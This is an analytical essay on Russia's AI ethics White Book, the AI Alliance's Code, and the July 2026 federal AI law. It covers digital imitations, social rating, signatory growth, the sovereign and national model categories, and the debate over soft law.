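The editors cite two surveys on how people respond to social rating. In the first, from 2018, 94% of Chinese respondents said they had changed their behaviour. In the second, half of the respondents in Southeast Asia would approve of such a system in their own country, and 15% were against it. Genia Kostka, who co-authored both surveys, also ran an experiment with 750 Chinese students. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Kostka, 2022) reports that the students' support fell significantly once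 they learned of the system's potential for repression. This finding strengthens the case for public discussion, provided that critics can take part freely.

The White Book is much more permissive about commercial scoring. A separate entry calls AI scoring in finance and retail ethical if it is transparent, avoids discrimination, protects data and remains under expert control. The entry reproduces a chart from a 2023 Bank of Russia report in which 55% of the organisations surveyed used social media data for scoring, and 47% used people's location. The White Book doesn't explain how to distinguish a credit score based on someone's social media from a social rating.

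### Digital imitations

The White Book takes its definition of digital imitations from the Commission's recommendations of April 2024. The definition is broad, covering not only appearance and voice but also other "unique physiological, psychological or behavioral parameters". The editors accept such imitations if they comply with the law and several ethical rules:

- A living person should give explicit consent, knowing the purpose of the copy, who will see it and under what conditions.
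- For a dead person, the relatives should consent. Relatives or friends may also make a copy for their own limited use, even if the deceased never agreed to it.
- For historical and cultural figures, creators should avoid offending people's feelings and beliefs, observe the law and "prevailing morality", and take into account the relatives' consent.
- Whoever shows the imitation should make it clear, continuously and explicitly, that AI created it.

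Creators should also avoid falsifying a person's behaviour or views. Anyone who makes a new imitation from an existing one needs fresh consent if the original person is still recognisable.

The labelling rule is rightly stricter than the editors' general advice on telling people about AI, because a convincing copy can make a real person appear to say things they never said. In a Russian poll that the book cites elsewhere, 73% of respondents wanted mandatory labels on AI output, up from 69% in 2023. Russia legislated on the subject in 2026.

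The rules for copies of the dead are weaker. They don't cover cases where relatives disagree or where the person refused while alive. The White Book cites researchers at Cornell University who warn that a copy may express views the deceased would have rejected. Relatives may not notice, or may prefer the new version. The head of Super Brain, a Chinese company that makes such copies, says it may take ten years to gather enough information to reproduce someone's way of thinking. Another Chinese company, Silicon Intelligence, offers what it calls an exact copy for 199 yuan (about $27.50) and needs only a minute of video.

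Digital copies of the dead may also harm people who are grieving. Members of the Commission discussed the psychological risks and voted to involve psychologists in preparing the recommendations. The editors call this a majority decision, although the option won 43% of the vote. In the entry, psychologist Olesya Vasilyeva thinks that talking to a copy maintains the illusion that the person is alive and prevents grieving. Marina Romanovskaya, also a psychologist, says it can deepen the trauma of someone in severe grief but may help in therapy, much as patients sometimes address an empty chair in place of a dead relative. Both warnings apply most strongly to close family, whom the editors allow to make private copies without the deceased's consent. The editors say only that the issue "requires serious additional consultation with a psychologist".

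Some of the White Book's examples have little to do with impersonation. American researchers built digital twins of more than 100 swimmers using sensors that took 512 readings a second, and European projects model patients' bodies to predict how they will respond to drugs or surgery. These models fit the Commission's broad definition, but people are unlikely to mistake them for the real person, so their benefits don't justify imitating someone's face or voice.

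### The law as a test of ethics

The White Book relies on the law in all four answers. AI may decide cases "if the law allows", cameras should follow "the procedure established by law", social rating needs a legal framework first, and digital imitations must respect each country's legal restrictions. This is reasonable because courts and police forces should not use powers that no law has given them, and a voluntary guide cannot authorise anyone to break the law.

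But legality is only a minimum. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, as Koula explains, an interference with privacy must also serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. Glukhin's arrest failed that kind of test, even though Russian courts had upheld his fine. The White Book's answers on surveillance and crime prediction do add respect for human rights, but give no way to tell when a camera network or a forecast has gone too far. An official deciding whether to use facial recognition at a demonstration would learn little beyond the need to check the law.

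This reliance on the law also fits poorly with the Code, which applies only to matters that the law leaves open. An ethical guide has the most to add in those cases. Where no law governs surveillance, the White Book requires only prior warning, which a sign at a metro station entrance could satisfy. It requires more of a company that makes an avatar of someone. The company needs that person's informed consent and a label that stays visible throughout.

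## The book's place in Russian AI governance

The White Book ranks low in Russian AI policy. *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) surveys the country's AI strategies, laws, standards and test schemes. It gives the Code one paragraph and does not mention the White Book, although Neznamov had been the book's editor-in-chief the year before.

### From the president's strategy down to the book

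The national AI strategy to 2030 is the top-level document in Russian AI governance. Vladimir Putin approved it in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The decree that introduced it, the President of the Russian Federation's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), requires annual progress reports and funding in every federal budget from 2020 to 2030. The revised strategy lists 28 areas for regulation, up from nine. Its aims include removing legal barriers to large models, deciding how far developers are responsible for them, and improving the rules of AI ethics. In February 2026 Putin established a presidential commission on AI development, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026).

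Until 2026, Russia's binding laws on AI dealt with particular uses of it. Under a July 2023 law, the owner of a website that recommends content must tell users that it does this, publish an explanation of how the technology works and give a contact address. The Commission's ethical guidelines on the same subject came out that September, so they followed the binding law instead of helping to prepare it.

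Makers of medical AI have to register their software with the state health regulator. Companies test self-driving vehicles in "sandboxes", trial schemes that exempt them from some rules. Neznamov and colleagues count 16 sandboxes, most of them in transport and health. Since July 2024 participants have had to insure themselves against harm to people and property, and a commission investigates who was responsible. The White Book's first entry is about whom a self-driving car should spare, but the law already partly covered the more practical question of who pays after a crash.

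Technical standards rank below the laws. A national committee had a programme of 131 standards for 2021–2024, covering fields from road transport to education. Certification is voluntary.

The Code ranks lower because only its signatories accept it. The White Book ranks lower still because a company can sign the Code without committing to any of the book's 42 answers.

### What signatories do

A new signatory has to appoint an ethics officer, but the Code has no penalty for failing to do so. The Commission has two ways of finding out about breaches. The AI Alliance's site describes a working group that draws up criteria for compliance and assesses members against them. The site also has a form where anyone can report unethical uses of AI, and the Commission promises a reply.

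Either could lead to a public finding against a member. But in April 2026 the site's news consisted mainly of signing ceremonies, meetings, awards and recommendations, and included no report of a breach or a sanction. At least one signatory had very likely broken a clause in four and a half years, so the Commission probably does not look very hard for breaches or does not publish what it finds.

Meanwhile the membership has grown quickly:

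| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | about 30 |
| 2023 | more than 200 |
| Mid-2024 | more than 400 |
| September 2024 | 820 |
| 2025 | more than 900 |
| April 2026 | 1,294 |

A single ceremony at the International Technology Congress brought in 423 organisations, more than half of the September 2024 total. These numbers show that the Alliance recruits well and that joining requires little, but not how many signatories build AI, how many ethics officers have any say over a product, or whether anyone has changed a system because of the Code.

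A little evidence on practice comes from *Assessment of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence*, by the Center for Artificial Intelligence at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow. The center surveyed 80 small and medium-sized IT companies in Moscow and the surrounding region. Of these, 49% did not know the Code and 82.5% set aside no money for ethics, although 60% were carrying out one to three AI projects a year. The companies named a lack of resources and of regulatory incentives as the main barriers.

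The researchers found these companies through newsletters, industry events and personal contacts, so the sample is not representative. It probably overstates awareness of the Code, since firms that attend industry events are more likely to have heard of it. The centre's director, Anna Abramova, also sits on the Commission, which makes an unfavourable result more believable. But the survey measures awareness and budgets, not compliance. A company may test its models properly without an ethics budget, or know about the Code and ignore it.

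### Soft law after the book

The Alliance has kept producing soft law since the White Book. On 25 April 2025 it held the signing ceremony for a separate code of ethics for AI in medicine and health care. The Commission's working group on medical AI is responsible for developing such standards. At least nine of its 14 members work for companies, including two from Sberbank's group and others from makers of diagnostic software. No patients' organisation is listed among the group's members or the White Book's contributors.

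An Advisory Council on AI ethics followed, with representatives of Russia's "traditional religions", a term that usually means Orthodox Christianity, Islam, Judaism and Buddhism. Religious leaders may well have something to add on AI copies of the dead or chatbots that console the lonely, but their presence does not make up for the absence of consumer and human rights groups.

The Alliance has also looked for signatories abroad. Fifteen foreign companies joined at a Russia–Africa forum, ten Belarusian organisations joined at two events in Belarus, and in 2025 the Alliance announced 33 more organisations from 22 countries. An International Expert Council, led by a Saudi consultant and a Russian academic, has 40 members from 23 countries, twelve of them African. Portugal is the only EU country represented, and there are no members from the United States or China. The council wants to write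 an international document on how different cultures apply ethical principles. This recruitment fits the state's strategy, which aims in part to promote Russian technologies and ethical standards abroad.

The White Book itself has had less influence since its launch. Its editors promised to take comments into account in later editions, but the site's news mentions only the launch and doesn't report any court, ministry or school adopting the book's advice. The clearest sign of its influence is the Commission's own question-and-answer page, which repeats the book's view on when to tell people they are dealing with AI.

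### The AI law of July 2026

Russia had no general AI law when the White Book appeared. The State Duma passed one on 8 July 2026. The technology outlet CNews reported that the bill went through three readings in two days. Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Russian Federation", and the official portal published it the same day.

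The first version of the bill was broader. It covered the whole AI market, divided liability among developers and users, and banned cross-border AI systems. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a presidential council of civil lawyers objected that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The drafters then removed the ban and the liability rules. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) lists compulsory labelling among the other provisions removed.

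What remains is a framework of 13 articles. Its definition of AI, which sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) summarises, covers technology that imitates human thinking and does intellectual work about as well as people or better. But the law regulates only large foundation models. According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, a program has to meet all six of these criteria:

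1. It performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level.
2. It has learned from data.
3. It finds patterns, provides information, makes decisions or predicts outcomes for goals that a person has set.
4. It serves as a basis for other software.
5. It has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
6. People use it for many different tasks.

The authors' examples include Sberbank's GigaChat, Yandex's YandexGPT, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. A billion parameters is a low threshold, because the models businesses use today have three billion or more, according to Denuo.

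#### Sovereign and national models

Within this class the law creates two privileged categories, called "sovereign" and "national". For either status, the developer must be a company under majority Russian control. Answers to users' requests have to come from data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the differences:

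| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | A Russian company, at every stage | A Russian company, which controls the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| Reproducibility | The developer can repeat the whole process, including training | No such requirement |

A company could therefore build a national model on an open Chinese one such as Qwen, but not a sovereign model.

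Both kinds of model must also pass a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists such values, including patriotism, strong families and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The law leaves the procedure to the government. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was to give "Russian AI its own color" (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026).

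In return, developers can get state support and access to data. They may also train these models on copyrighted works without the owners' consent, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely available. The government can reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models, probably starting with state information systems. Foreign models otherwise remain legal.

#### Dates and by-laws

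The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on labelling, copyright and developers' duties take effect on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector for Russian models, systems in that sector that already use other models on that date may keep them until 1 September 2032, as long as their data stays in Russia.

The government has yet to adopt the law's by-laws. Officials and technology companies met in August to discuss them, and *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the government's newspaper, wrote that the law's practical application would largely depend on them. Criteria for national status were circulating by then, and CNews reported that far from every AI company would meet them. On 27 November the digital ministry released draft by-laws it had written with the industry, which the news site Life.ru reported had gone out for public discussion. According to a State Duma announcement,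 its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, has said that parliament must return to the law's main provisions before the end of the year.

### The law beside the book

The law and the White Book overlap less than their subjects suggest. Denuo points out that the law does not cover specialised AI, computer vision or traditional machine learning. This excludes many of the systems in the White Book's hardest cases, such as tools that read X-rays, cameras that recognise faces and programs that score borrowers. Legal rules take precedence over the Code, but this law does not apply to most of what the Code covers.

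| Matter | White Book | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Creators should label a digital imitation clearly and continuously | Users may label AI-made audio and images; model owners and large platforms must make this possible |
| Information about models | Developers should disclose goals, methods and suitable uses | Developers of sovereign and national models must keep technical documentation and set rules for use |
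| Harm | The law of each industry decides who is liable | Parliament dropped the rules on liability for harm |
| Values | Mostly human rights, with "prevailing morality" for copies of historical figures | Sovereign and national models must pass a check against Russian law and traditional values |

The law on labels is weaker than the White Book's advice. A platform with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must give them a way to mark AI-made content, but nobody has to use it, and someone who makes a false video of a politician is the least likely to. The rule also covers only sound and images, not machine-written text. The White Book advises that the person showing an imitation should label it, though no one can enforce this.

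The documentation requirement is the closest any ethical recommendation has come to becoming binding. Developers of sovereign and national models must record the models' main parameters and limits in enough detail for someone to assess their security. In its 2023 recommendations on transparency, the Commission recommended that developers tell the public about such limits. The documentation requirement differs in that the records are for an assessor, and it applies only to companies that seek sovereign or national status for their models.

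Other advice in the White Book remains voluntary. The law firms' summaries include no duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, no right to challenge an automated decision and no requirement to get consent for a digital copy of a person. Providers must tell users who owns the rights to what a model generates, but this does not help people affected by automated decisions, such as rejected job applicants.

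The most important gap is liability for harm. The White Book left medical liability to the law, and Putin had told the government several times since 2021 to work out who is responsible when AI causes harm. The law makes those who break its rules liable, but sl.legal notes that the authorities have not yet set any penalties. The law does not help a patient injured by a faulty system, who still has to rely on the older rules for hospitals and medical equipment.

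### The argument over soft law

Neznamov and colleagues defend a "hybrid" approach that combines laws, ethics and technical standards. They argue that flexible rules can balance innovation against the public interest better than a single comprehensive act like the EU's, and they call ethics a key tool for developing AI safely and protecting human rights. The history of the 2026 bill supports them to some extent. The liability rules failed partly because lawyers thought they were badly made, and by then the Code had offered some guidance for almost five years. A voluntary body can also take up subjects on which parliament may never legislate, such as emotional attachment to chatbots.

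The White Book cites surveys in which the share of developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle to AI fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. These figures give little indication that binding rules were stifling the industry, so the need to spare developers from them looks less pressing. However, the developers were not yet subject to a general AI law, so the surveys do not show how they would feel about a strict one.

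The argument that soft law serves industry rests on who writes it and how little it costs companies. People from Sberbank and Yandex, which both make large foundation models, edited the White Book. The researchers at MGIMO, who are not hostile to the Code, found few incentives for smaller firms to take ethics seriously and called for grants and training. Grants might help firms that want to test their models but lack the money, though they would do nothing about firms that profit from skipping the tests. Drafting the by-laws with industry raises the same concern, because the companies involved may help decide which of their competitors qualify for support.

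Other critics see the state as the main beneficiary. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes the law as the culmination of a campaign to turn Russian AI into an instrument of propaganda. It cites complaints from officials, including former president Dmitry Medvedev, that Russian models were too liberal and insufficiently patriotic, and nationalists' anger that chatbots would not flatly call occupied Ukrainian regions part of Russia. The centre is writing about a country that invaded its own, and its claim that the models are losing all objectivity goes further than this evidence. The values check has not started, and developers can decline the status, though they will have less choice if the government reserves schools or public services for approved models.

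The two criticisms are easier to reconcile than they seem because the Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, which employs the Commission's chairman. Sberbank is a leading AI developer, and the state also uses it to carry out economic policy.

Neither criticism proves that the White Book is propaganda. Most of the material it gathers on social rating, for instance, is critical of the practice. The problem is that its answers defer to the law so often. If the values check required a model to give an official answer about the war, a developer who wanted to refuse would find more help in the book's general appeals to human rights than in its advice to follow the law.
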